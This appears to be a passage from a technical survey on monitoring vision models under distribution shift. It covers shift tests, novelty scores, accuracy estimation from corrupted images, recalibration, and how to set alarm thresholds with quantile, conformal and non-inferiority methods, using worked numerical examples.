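Simple pixel statistics take even less computation. Brightness is the mean grey value of an image, and contrast is the standard deviation of its grey values. A common measure of sharpness is the variance of the Laplacian, which at each pixel is four times the pixel's value minus the values of its four neighbours. The Laplacian is zero where the image is uniform and large in magnitude at edges.

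A photograph with grey values between 0 and 1 might have a contrast of 0.25 and a sharpness of 0.010. ImageNet-C fog at severity 1 keeps 40% of the scene's contrast, so contrast falls to about 0.10. Sharpness is proportional to the square of contrast, so it falls to about 0.0016. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 raises contrast only slightly, to √(0.25² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.26, but it adds about 20 × 0.08² = 0.128 to sharpness because the squared weights in the Laplacian sum to 20.

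| Change | Brightness | Contrast | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Moves towards the brightness of the fog | Falls | Falls |
| Noise | Little change | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Blur | Little change | Falls slightly | Falls steeply |
| Style | Depends on the style | Depends on the style | Depends on the style |

Contrast is therefore the best of the three statistics for detecting fog, and sharpness is best for noise and blur. One statistic is not enough, because changes can cancel out. For example, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 would bring the foggy photograph's sharpness back to about 0.010, while its contrast stayed low. Calculating the statistics separately for each part of the image also helps, since real fog hides distant objects first.

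Style changes call for a test on features, because stylisation directly alters feature means and standard deviations. Features also carry information about severity. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) followed images through the layers of vision transformers and CLIP, and found that clean and corrupted images became easier to separate as severity rose.

This ranking follows mainly from the formulas, and the experiments don't fully test it. Rabanser and colleagues left out fog, blur and style, while Bansal and colleagues left out fog and style.

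### Novelty scores for single images

A novelty score measures how far one image lies from the source images in feature space. The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of normal variation:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the new image's list of features, μ is the mean of the source features, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and an image lies 2 units from the mean on both. The image is therefore 1 standard deviation from the mean on the first feature and 4 on the second, so d is √(1 + 16), or about 4.1. Another common score is the distance to the nearest source images, which suits source data that form several separate clusters.

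Single images give much weaker evidence than batches. Almansour and Tonguz compared six scores on the same pair of aerial collections. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen source image. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mahalanobis distance did best at 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary softmax score. With the cut-off set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the six scores misclassified 83% to 88% of the other. The collections differ in both location and camera, so the results don't show which score is best for fog, blur or style.

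### A detected change may be harmless

All these methods detect changes in the image distribution, P(X), but the operator wants to know whether risk has changed. In an invented example, a roadside camera's classifier is 94% accurate, and the operator tolerates a drop of five points. The monitor compares the average brightness of 1,000 new images with that of 1,000 source images, and brightness has a standard deviation of 0.10 across images.

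| | Accuracy within tolerance | Accuracy below tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | New exposure setting: brightness up 0.03, p < 0.001, accuracy 94% | Thick fog: brightness up 0.20, p < 0.001, accuracy 60% |
| **No alarm** | Ordinary day: brightness up 0.001, p = 0.82, accuracy 94% | Dirt on a small part of the lens: brightness down 0.002, p = 0.65, accuracy 85% |

The exposure setting causes a false alarm, and the dirt goes undetected. A more sensitive test might detect the dirt, but it would also respond to more harmless changes. Larger batches make the false alarm more likely. The p-value for the exposure change falls from 0.34 with 20 images in each set to 0.03 with 100 and below 0.001 with 1,000.

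Bar-Shalom and colleagues report a similar case. Zooming out slightly lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.8 points, and a faint adversarial change lowered it by 5.2 points. If a drop of up to five points is tolerable, only the adversarial change is harmful. The table gives the AUROC of the KS test on softmax outputs for separating changed batches from unchanged ones.

| Images per batch | Zoom, harmless | Adversarial change, harmful |
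|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The result of a test on raw pixels also doesn't depend on the model being monitored. In the same experiments, one level of Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 by 5.8 points and that of a small vision transformer by 24.6. With a tolerance of ten points, the noise is harmful only for the transformer, but the test gives the same p-value for both models.

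Shift measures can also flag natural changes that do not reduce performance. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied a tumour classifier to tissue images from two new hospitals. All four of their shift measures, including MMD and a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones, flagged both hospitals. The AUROC for separating tumours from healthy tissue fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital but rose slightly at the second, even though the Mahalanobis shift was about twice as large there.

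*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found the same pattern in tabular data. On four datasets where accuracy fell by less than 4.84 points, MMD, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance all detected a shift with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Because the researchers chose these cases, the results don't show what share of detected shifts would be harmful in ordinary operation, but they do show that a larger shift score does not reliably mean a larger loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues cite false alarms on harmless shifts as a reason to monitor disagreement instead.

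Studies can also differ on which changes they treat as harmless. *USAD* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial images, treats CIFAR-10.1 as a harmless shift and counts it as a success that fewer than 10% of the batches set off the alarm. The D3M paper treats the same images as a harmful shift and counts every missed batch as a failure. Reported detection and false alarm rates are therefore comparable only if the studies count the same changes as harmless.

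The way an operator collects images can also cause false alarms. If the source images cover a whole day and the new batch covers one evening, the test will detect the difference in lighting. Consecutive video frames can cause false alarms too, because they show nearly the same scene and the standard p-values assume independent images. Pullu and colleagues tested KS on online shopping data, and it raised an alarm in every time window, with or without an added change. They attribute this to columns that resemble identification numbers, combined with differences in how they sampled the old and new data.

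### Why these tests are still useful

Tests on pixels, or on features from a separate network, require no assumptions about the deployed model. They work even when a supplier's model returns only a class name, and the model's overconfidence does not affect them. When InternVL3.5-2B's accuracy collapsed in simulated fog, its average stated confidence rose slightly, but the fog would have lowered the images' contrast.

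Guan and Zhou recommend using shift tests as an early warning and the model's confidence as a sign of actual harm. This approach worked at their two hospitals, where average confidence fell at the first and rose at the second. It would have failed for InternVL3.5-2B if the operator had dismissed the warning because of the model's stated confidence.

Shift tests can also help find the cause of a change. A fall in sharpness on one camera suggests a focus problem or a dirty lens, while a fall in contrast on every camera in a district suggests weather. The old-versus-new classifier can pick out the images it most confidently identifies as new. Rabanser and colleagues used this to explain an alarm on the original MNIST test set, which researchers had assumed matched the training set. Many of the selected images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right,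 a real but harmless difference.

They suggest having people label the most unusual images and checking the deployed model's answers against those labels. In their experiments, this approximated the model's accuracy on the new data well with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. However, the most unusual images may be harder than the rest, so errors on them can overstate the overall drop in accuracy.

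## Learning from corrupted images with known labels

A shift test can detect that the images have changed, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy has dropped. To measure the drop, developers can run the deployed model on a labelled corruption set, covering every corruption at every severity. For each one, they record the model's accuracy and a label-free signal, such as average confidence or the distance between old and new features. They then fit a regression to these pairs and use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled batches from the signal alone.

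The 15 main corruptions in ImageNet-C, each at five severities, give 75 pairs of corruption and severity. These pairs carry less information than 75 independent measurements would, because the measurements at the five severities of one corruption, such as fog, lie along a single curve. The curve for another corruption, such as blur, may look quite different.

### Automatic evaluation

*Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) introduced this approach as automatic model evaluation. Deng and Zheng took labelled images that the classifier had not seen in training and made many altered copies of the whole set. For each copy, they cut out the objects, pasted them onto patches of a randomly chosen photograph, and applied three of six alterations, such as rotation or a change in brightness or sharpness, at random strengths. Each altered set provided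 one pair for training the regression, and they used 2,000 sets for handwritten digits and 1,000 for photographs of 12 kinds of object.

Their signal is the Fréchet distance between the classifier's features on its training images and on the new images:

FD = ‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features, μ′ and Σ′ are those of the new features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)². If fog lowers a feature's mean from 5 to 3 and its standard deviation from 2 to 1, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5.

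Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91 across the altered sets. Deng and Zheng fitted a straight line to predict accuracy from the distance alone, and trained a small neural network on the distance, the feature means and a summary of the covariances. They tested both on five collected datasets, alongside a count of the answers with confidence above a fixed cut-off. All values are percentages.

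| Test images | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network | Confidence above 0.7 | Confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 10.1 | 7.0 |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 43.6 | 32.9 |
| PASCAL (photographs) | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 78.6 |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |

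The network's root-mean-square error was 1.5 points on digits and 3.0 on photographs, compared with 9.9 and 8.6 for the linear fit. Counting answers with confidence above 0.7 was more accurate than the network on photographs, but its error on digits was 18.1 points.

Among the photographic test sets, the line did worst on Caltech. Caltech's plain backgrounds make its distance from the cluttered training scenes large, but its objects are easy to recognise. The network did better because it also receives the feature means, which indicate what kind of change has occurred. However, it needs far more altered sets than the line, which worked with as few as 50.

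### A fit with five points

Suppose the developers of a roadside camera measure its classifier in simulated fog and get these five pairs.

| Fréchet distance | Measured accuracy | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 4 | 85% | 84.0% |
| 6 | 79% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 72% | 73.0% |

The average distance is 4 and the average accuracy is 84%. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from these averages and adding the results gives −110, and the squared deviations of the distances add up to 40. The slope is therefore −110/40 = −2.75, and the line is

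estimated accuracy = 95 − 2.75 × distance

The line is within one point of every measured accuracy, and its R² is 0.99. For a new batch at a distance of 5, it gives a plausible estimate of about 81%. For a batch at 16, twice the largest distance in the fit, it gives 51%. But the measured accuracy falls by 4, 5, 6 and then 7 points from each row to the next. If that pattern continues, the true accuracy at 16 would be 34%, so the estimate would be 17 points too high. At a distance of 40, the line predicts an impossible accuracy of −15%.

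The monitor can still raise an alarm correctly despite this error. With a tolerance of five points, the operator wants an alarm below 89%, and both 51% and 34% are far below that. A different corruption could lead to a missed alarm. If blur lowers accuracy by eight points per unit of distance, a blurred batch at 1.5 has a true accuracy of 82%, but the fog line gives 91%, so the monitor raises no alarm. A check for extrapolation would not catch the mistake, because the distance is well inside the fitted range.

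### Choosing what to fit

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) fitted regressions on ImageNet-C corruptions to predict the accuracy of a range of ImageNet classifiers. They grouped similar corruptions together so that no regression was tested on a corruption similar to one it was trained on. Most signals, including the Fréchet distance, were informative about unfamiliar synthetic corruptions. On natural changes, average confidence did better than the distances, even without a regression. The change in average confidence, which DoC uses, was the most reliable signal and reduced the error in predicted accuracy on natural changes by 46%.

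A fitted slope corrects DoC's assumption that confidence and accuracy fall by equal amounts. But the slope can vary even within one corruption. In the fog experiment with Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy fell about 2.3 times as much as confidence at 31 metres of visibility, and 3.4 times as much at 8 metres.

Object detectors need other signals because they have to locate objects as well as name them. A typical detector proposes many overlapping boxes and discards the duplicates. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, compare the discarded boxes with the ones that remain. Detection tends to be poor when low-confidence boxes closely match their discarded neighbours, and good when confident boxes have confident neighbours. They score both patterns and use a linear regression on the two scores to predict mean average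 precision, a standard measure of detection quality. Their tests left out one source dataset at a time but kept the same corruption types, so the results don't show how the regression handles a new corruption.

Each of these regressions also applies to only one model. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) instead trains an evaluator across many models, so that it can adapt to a new model from a small labelled set.

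### Recalibrating confidence on perturbed images

Developers can also use corrupted images to correct the confidence itself. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, do this with Gaussian noise:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on clean validation images.
2. Space ten target accuracies evenly between chance level and the clean accuracy.
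3. For each target, search for the amount of noise that brings the model to that accuracy.
4. Pool the ten noisy copies and fit the calibration method to the pool instead of to clean images.

For a model with ten classes and a clean accuracy of 91%, the targets are 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 91%.

They tried this with several calibration methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from confidence to accuracy. The table gives the average ECE over the test changes, which were rotations, shears, shifts and zooms for CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-C corruptions for ImageNet.

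| Model | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, clean images | Isotonic, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |

Fitting on validation images with added Gaussian noise improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks tested and temperature scaling for nine. The ImageNet tests included shot, impulse and speckle noise, which resemble Gaussian noise, so the averages may slightly overstate the method's benefit.

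Temperature scaling improved calibration on corrupted images but worsened it on clean ones, where the calibration error rose to about that of an uncalibrated model. The method fits a single temperature to the whole pool, in which the model is right only about half the time, so it makes the model underconfident on clean images. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem, but it can change the model's answers, and it reduced accuracy substantially when the validation set was small.

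Tomani and colleagues also replaced the graded noise with the four extra corruptions from ImageNet-C. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, this gave an error of 0.102 with temperature scaling and 0.127 with isotonic regression, about two to two and a half times as high as with graded noise, possibly because they had tuned the noise to cover every level of accuracy. But the test changes were all geometric, so this doesn't establish that noise is the better choice for monitoring models in fog or snow.

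*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) uses increasing strengths of one known corruption instead. One version picks the strength that best matches the unlabelled new images, and the other pools all the strengths.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that how well recalibration on altered images works is limited by how closely the alterations match the real change. They compared other calibration methods on eight tasks with natural changes, such as new hospital scanners. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, helped most. Simple temperature scaling with these pictures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. But the pictures often worsened calibration on unshifted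 images, and often did so too when the researchers combined several models.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested standard recalibration methods on CIFAR-100 images with simulated corruptions and found that they degraded most under heavy noise.

### Predicting a detector's behaviour from one image

An object detector scores each candidate box and reports only the boxes that score above its decision threshold. Raising this threshold removes false detections but also loses real objects. The monitor has a separate alarm threshold, and changing it does not affect which boxes the detector reports.

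In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) train a monitor to predict from a single unlabelled image how the detector would behave at every decision threshold under the current conditions. The monitor outputs curves for recall (here the share of people the detector finds), precision (the share of the detector's boxes that match a person) and false detections.

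The training works as follows:

1. Apply 17 corruptions at severities 3 to 5 to labelled photographs. With the clean images, this makes 18 conditions.
2. Run the detector on each condition, move the decision threshold from 0 to 1, and record the curves over all the images.
3. Summarise the detector's internal features for each image, and train a small network to predict the curves of that image's condition. The network predicts the values at 16 thresholds and interpolates between them.

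The target for an image of a foggy street is therefore the average behaviour in fog, even if the people in that image are unusually easy to find. One image can be enough because it only has to show what the condition is. Averaging the predictions over 32 images reduced the error in the precision–recall curve from 0.053 to 0.044, and using more images hardly helped.

Becker and colleagues tested the monitor with YOLOv10-Nano, a small detector, on 1,650 photographs, each in 52 clean and corrupted versions. One measure was the average absolute gap between the predicted and measured ROC curves, which plot recall against the rate of false detections. The gap was 0.043 for the monitor and 0.108 for a baseline that ignored the image and always returned the average curve.

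An operator could build an alarm on these predictions. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.26 and the monitor predicts that the detector now finds 55% of people, compared with 75% in clear weather. An alarm threshold of 70% recall would trigger an alarm. Becker and colleagues didn't test alarms. They used the curves to reset the decision threshold to the value with the highest predicted F1, which combines precision and recall:

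F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Decision threshold | Average F1 over 18 conditions |
|---|---|
| Best value for clean images, 0.264 | 0.641 |
| One lower value for all images, 0.175 | 0.654 |
| Monitor's choice for each image | 0.660 |
| Best value for each condition, chosen with test labels | 0.662 |

Lowering the threshold once would thus achieve about two-thirds of the monitor's gain. The monitor raised overall recall from 0.512 to 0.566, but it also more than doubled false detections, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. An operator who needs fewer false detections can instead ask for the highest recall within a limit, such as 0.1 false detections per image. With the raw predictions, false detections exceeded that limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions. After Becker and colleagues added a safety margin using validation labels, they found no violations in the test conditions.

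### Why the adapted threshold is slightly worse in fog

In fog, the monitor lowered F1 from 0.810 to 0.806, even though its training data included fog. The best decision threshold for foggy images was 0.277, close to the clean-image value of 0.264, but the monitor set it to 0.220 on average. This lower threshold let the detector find a few more people, but the added false detections outweighed that gain.

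The drop in F1 on fog probably comes from uncertainty about the condition. When an image could belong to several conditions, the training loss favours a blend of their curves. Most of the corruptions need a much lower decision threshold than fog does, so blending lowers the chosen threshold. F1 also fell slightly for clean, brightened and strongly saturated images. These three conditions and fog have the highest optimal thresholds, from 0.272 to 0.282, so an error towards the average could only lower the chosen threshold. The drop on fog is small, but it shows that an adaptive monitor can do harm when the detector is still working well.

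### Leaving one corruption type out

The main test used new photographs but the same 18 conditions as training. To test the monitor on an unfamiliar corruption, Becker and colleagues removed one type from the training and validation data and measured the monitor on that type alone. The table shows the gap between the predicted and measured ROC curves.

| Corruption | Included in training | Left out of training | Average curve, ignoring the image |
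|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.151 |
| Fog | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0.134 |
| Glass blur | 0.040 | 0.094 | 0.056 |

Leaving Gaussian noise out of the training data made it barely harder for the detector, probably because shot, impulse and speckle noise remained. These three affect the detector much as Gaussian noise does, with best decision thresholds of 0.135, 0.100 and 0.177, compared with 0.113 for Gaussian noise.

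The training data also included corruptions similar to glass blur, but they were a poor guide to it. The best thresholds for defocus, Gaussian and motion blur are between 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.079 for glass blur. When glass blur was left out of training, the monitor's threshold for it was off by 0.110 on average. Thresholds can't go below zero, so most of these errors must have been upwards, towards the values that suit the other blurs. The monitor apparently detected the blur but mispredicted its effects. Its curves were worse than the average curve, which doesn't use the image.

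Similar names or appearances are therefore a poor guide to which corruptions a monitor can handle, so developers have to compare the measured curves. Across the whole experiment, belonging to the same family, such as blur or noise, predicted similar detector behaviour only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

The monitor was also less accurate on new severities and combinations. When the training data contained severities 3 and 5 but not 4, the average error over three types of curve at severity 4 was 0.085, compared with 0.053 when severity 4 was included. In a later experiment with pairs of corruptions applied together, the error was 0.081 for pairs absent from training and 0.045 for single corruptions at new strengths. The average curve had much larger errors, 0.204 and 0.160 respectively, so the monitor still extracted useful information from the images.

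The left-out results come from one training run each and cover only three corruptions, so the sizes of the increases are uncertain. But they show a weakness that a random split of the images hides. A random split puts every corruption in both the training and test data, so it measures how well the monitor recognises corruptions it has already seen in new photographs. Glass blur was the easiest of the three corruptions under the random split, with a gap of 0.040, but the hardest when it was left out of training.

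## Choosing the alarm threshold

The alarm threshold determines which signal values are high or low enough to trigger an alarm. Developers can set a quantile threshold using only clean source batches, which fixes how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Alternatively, they can use a corruption set to set a harm-labelled threshold, which lets them weigh missed failures against false alarms.

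### Quantile thresholds

Developers can set the threshold at a quantile, as D3M does. They compute the signal on many batches of held-out source images and choose the value that only a fraction α of the batches exceed. With 1,000 batches and α = 0.05, 50 batches exceed the threshold.

The calibration batches have to go through the same steps as the new ones. Nguyen and colleagues keep the batch size, the number of alternative sets of answers and the temperature the same before and after deployment. The number of sets matters because the largest of 5,000 disagreement rates is usually higher than the largest of 500.

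Batch size affects almost every signal because small batches vary more. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) counted the false alarms of several shift tests over 30 days of continuous monitoring. The population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on nearly all 30 days when batches had fewer than 200 samples, but quickly stabilized as batches grew. PSI sorts the data into bins and adds up (q − p) ln(q/p), where p and q are the old and new shares in each bin. Users commonly compare it with a fixed threshold such as 0.2. With ten bins and 50 new images, sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, so a fixed threshold would explain the false alarms. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the PSI values from source batches of the same size allows for this noise.

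### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values turn the same idea into an exact statement about false alarms. Suppose high values of the signal are suspicious. The developers have signals s₁ to sₙ from n source batches, and a new batch has signal s. Then

p = (1 + number of source signals at or above s) / (n + 1)

and the monitor raises an alarm if p is at most α. With 99 source batches, three of which have a signal at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100 = 0.04. The monitor raises an alarm at α = 0.05 but not at α = 0.01.

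The p-value is valid if the source and new batches are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 signals is equally likely. Independent batches from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but batches from consecutive minutes of video usually do not. If the condition holds and n = 99, the new signal is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. This argument works for any signal, including the output of a neural network, even if nobody fully understands how the network produces it.

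The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which limits how low the false alarm rate can be set. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a paper on failure monitors for robots, reports that five calibration runs are too few to set a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate. With five runs the smallest p-value is 1/6, or 17%, so a monitor with α = 0.10 would never raise an alarm. Resampling the same images into thousands of batches doesn't remove the limit, because those batches are not independent.

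The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected, so the false alarm rate with the one set it has can differ from that average. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation for a detector of adversarial images, using 100 random calibration sets of each size and a target false alarm rate of 5% on CIFAR-10.

| Calibration images | Average false alarm rate | Standard deviation | Exceeded by 5% of sets |
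|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

The standard deviation in the last row is somewhat too low because the sets came from the same 5,000 images, so two sets of 2,500 share about half their contents. For independent sets, it is about √[α(1 − α)/n], or 0.44 points. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) constructs stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but they lower the detection rate.

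They also show why a monitor can't just compute a p-value for each image and pool them over a batch. Fisher's method, a standard way to pool p-values, adds up −2 ln p and compares the total with a known distribution. It assumes the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration images. If those images have unusually low signals, every new image looks suspicious. For large samples, the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645/√(1 + γ), where γ is the number of new images divided by the number of calibration images. The rate is 9% for 500 new images and 1,000 calibration images, and 20.5% when there are three times as many new images as calibration images. Developers can correct this by adjusting the critical value, or avoid it by treating whole batches as the units, as in the formula for p.

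Valid p-values don't guarantee that the monitor will detect anything. A signal that returns a random number regardless of the images has valid p-values, but it raises an alarm on 5% of batches whether the images are clean or show thick fog.

### Thresholds from labelled corruptions

A quantile threshold does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Developers can separate them using a corruption set, on which they measure accuracy to see which corruptions and severities are harmful. They compute the signal on many batches from each combination of corruption and severity and record how often each candidate threshold would raise an alarm.

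In an invented example, a roadside classifier is 94% accurate on clear images, and the tolerated drop is five points. The monitor raises an alarm when the classifier's average confidence over a batch falls below the threshold. These batch averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Fog severity | Accuracy | Average confidence | Harmful? | Alarms at 0.93 | Alarms at 0.92 | Alarms at 0.91 | Alarms at 0.90 |
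|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 0.950 | No | 2% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| 1 | 93% | 0.940 | No | 16% | 2% | <1% | <1% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.925 | No | 69% | 31% | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | 87% | 0.910 | Yes | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 4 | 78% | 0.870 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | >99% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.800 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A quantile threshold with α = 0.05 would be 0.934 here, and it would raise an alarm on 80% of batches at severity 2, where the shift is harmless.

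Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the operator has to choose a point on it. One way is to require a detection rate, such as 80%, and take the threshold that meets it with the fewest false alarms. Another is to minimise the expected cost per batch:

cost = π × c(miss) × (1 − D) + (1 − π) × c(false) × F

D is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, π is the share of batches with a harmful shift, and the two values of c are the costs of a missed failure and a false alarm.

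### The mix of severities

Both D and F are averages over conditions, so they depend on how common each condition is. A corruption set usually contains every severity equally often, unlike real weather. Suppose that in deployment 80% of harmful fog is severity 3, 15% is severity 4 and 5% is severity 5. Among the harmless batches, 90% are clear, 8% are severity 1 and 2% are severity 2. A harmful shift affects one batch in 100. The table gives the loss per 100 batches, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50.

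| Threshold | Equal mix: false alarms | Equal mix: detected | Equal mix: cost | Deployment: false alarms | Deployment: detected | Deployment: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 29% | 99% | 29 | 5% | 98% | 6 |
| 0.92 | 11% | 95% | 14 | 1% | 87% | 7 |
| 0.91 | 2% | 83% | 11 | <1% | 60% | 20 |
| 0.90 | <1% | 72% | 14 | <1% | 33% | 34 |

On the equal mix, a threshold of 0.91 has the lowest cost. It also raises the fewest false alarms of any threshold that meets the required detection rate of 80%. In deployment, it detects only 60% of harmful batches, and its cost is more than three times that of a 0.93 threshold. The equal mix contains too many severe cases, which any threshold detects, and too many borderline harmless cases.

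*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a monitor for a model that outlines structures in surgical video. With one threshold for all severities, the monitor missed 10% of failures overall but 50.5% of those at severity 1. In a related test, also with a single threshold, it raised false alarms on 8.0% of correctly outlined frames at severity 1, 40.4% at severity 3 and 8.9% at severity 5. A single error rate for the whole test set would not show these differences between severities.

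Developers with weather records can reweight the severities to match the expected weather. Without records, it is safer to apply the required detection rate to the mildest harmful condition. In the fog example, detecting 80% of severity 3 batches requires a threshold of 0.92, which also raises an alarm on 31% of severity 2 batches. *Beyond Uncertainty* instead sets a separate threshold for each severity, a method called Mondrian calibration. This spreads the misses more evenly, but a deployed monitor would have to estimate the severity from the images to use it.

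### Which corruptions to include

Using more kinds of corruption to set the threshold doesn't necessarily improve it. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this for single-image monitors. They combined three image sets, two networks and four signals into 24 monitors and tested each against nine threats: three kinds of image from unfamiliar classes, three adversarial attacks, and changes in brightness, pixelation and blur.

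The threshold for each threat was set in four ways: on clean images alone, on clean images plus that threat, on clean images plus the other eight threats, and on clean images plus all nine threats. Clean images plus the expected threat worked best. Adding the other eight made the threshold worse, and including the expected threat in that larger pool no longer helped because it was a small part of the pool. When the threat was unknown, clean images alone were the better choice.

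An example in Dang and colleagues' results suggests that this happened because the varied threats spread out the scores of both right and wrong answers, so the best threshold for the pool suited no single threat. But the pool mixed blur with attacks and unfamiliar classes, and they suggest that a narrower group of related threats might work better. Their finding is therefore a reason to leave out irrelevant distortions when setting the threshold, but only weak evidence against pooling fog, snow and rain for an outdoor camera. They also compared methods by rank, which doesn't show how large the differences were.

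The choice of threshold also depends on the measure that developers optimise. Dang and colleagues first used F1, and in 116 of 864 runs the chosen threshold rejected every image in the test set. This can happen when most images in the tuning data are errors, because rejecting everything then gives high precision as well as perfect recall. They compared two remedies, balancing the classes before computing F1 and using the geometric mean, √[D × (1 − F)], instead. Balanced F1 missed fewer errors, while the geometric mean led to fewer false rejections. The geometric mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything, and it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

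### The suitability filter

Most alarms presume that the model is fine until there is evidence of a problem. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., 2025) instead presumes that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m, which serves as the tolerance, until there is evidence that it hasn't. Medical researchers use the same approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one.

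The filter first estimates the probability that each answer is right. It does this with a logistic regression on 12 signals, such as the highest confidence, the entropy and the largest logit, fitted on labelled source images set aside for the purpose. It then compares the average probability on n new images with the average on n₀ test images from the source data:

t = (mean(new) + m − mean(test)) / √[s²(new)/n + s²(test)/n₀]

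Here s is the standard deviation of the probabilities. The formula is Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different sizes and variances. If t is large enough, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

Suppose the average is 0.80 on 2,000 test images (standard deviation 0.25) and 0.77 on 500 new images (standard deviation 0.28). With a margin of five points, t is 0.02/0.0137 = 1.46 and the one-sided p-value is 0.07, so the result is inconclusive at α = 0.05. With 2,000 new images and the same averages and standard deviations, t is 2.38, the p-value is 0.009, and the model is suitable.

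If the probabilities are accurate on average, at most a share α of unacceptable batches will pass as suitable. With α = 0.05, an operator who treats every inconclusive result as an alarm will therefore detect at least 95% of unacceptable batches, which a quantile threshold can't guarantee. But the operator no longer controls the false alarm rate. With batches of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 38% of unchanged batches would be inconclusive and so trigger false alarms.

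The condition about accurate probabilities is hard to meet in fog. If the estimates are too high by Δ(test) on the source data and Δ(new) on the new images, the corrected margin is

m′ = m + Δ(test) − Δ(new)

If an estimate is right on source images but two points too high in fog, the margin shrinks from five points to three. The new average of 0.77 then equals the lowest acceptable value, and no batch size is large enough to show that the model is suitable. Measuring Δ(new) requires labelled images from the new conditions. Pouget and colleagues prove that the correction restores the guarantee, and note that no guarantee is possible without knowing the estimation errors. They suggest that the model's owner occasionally label a small sample.

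The paper's own experiments omitted the correction and set m to zero. On satellite images from new years and regions, the filter wrongly chose "suitable" in 1.8% of decisions on less accurate batches, below the target of 5%. It made no such error in the 8,400 cases where accuracy had fallen by more than three points. Those cases come from nearly 29,000 comparisons, which are far from independent because they reuse 46 groups of images and three trained models. The image tests used natural changes, so they don't cover simulated fog or noise.

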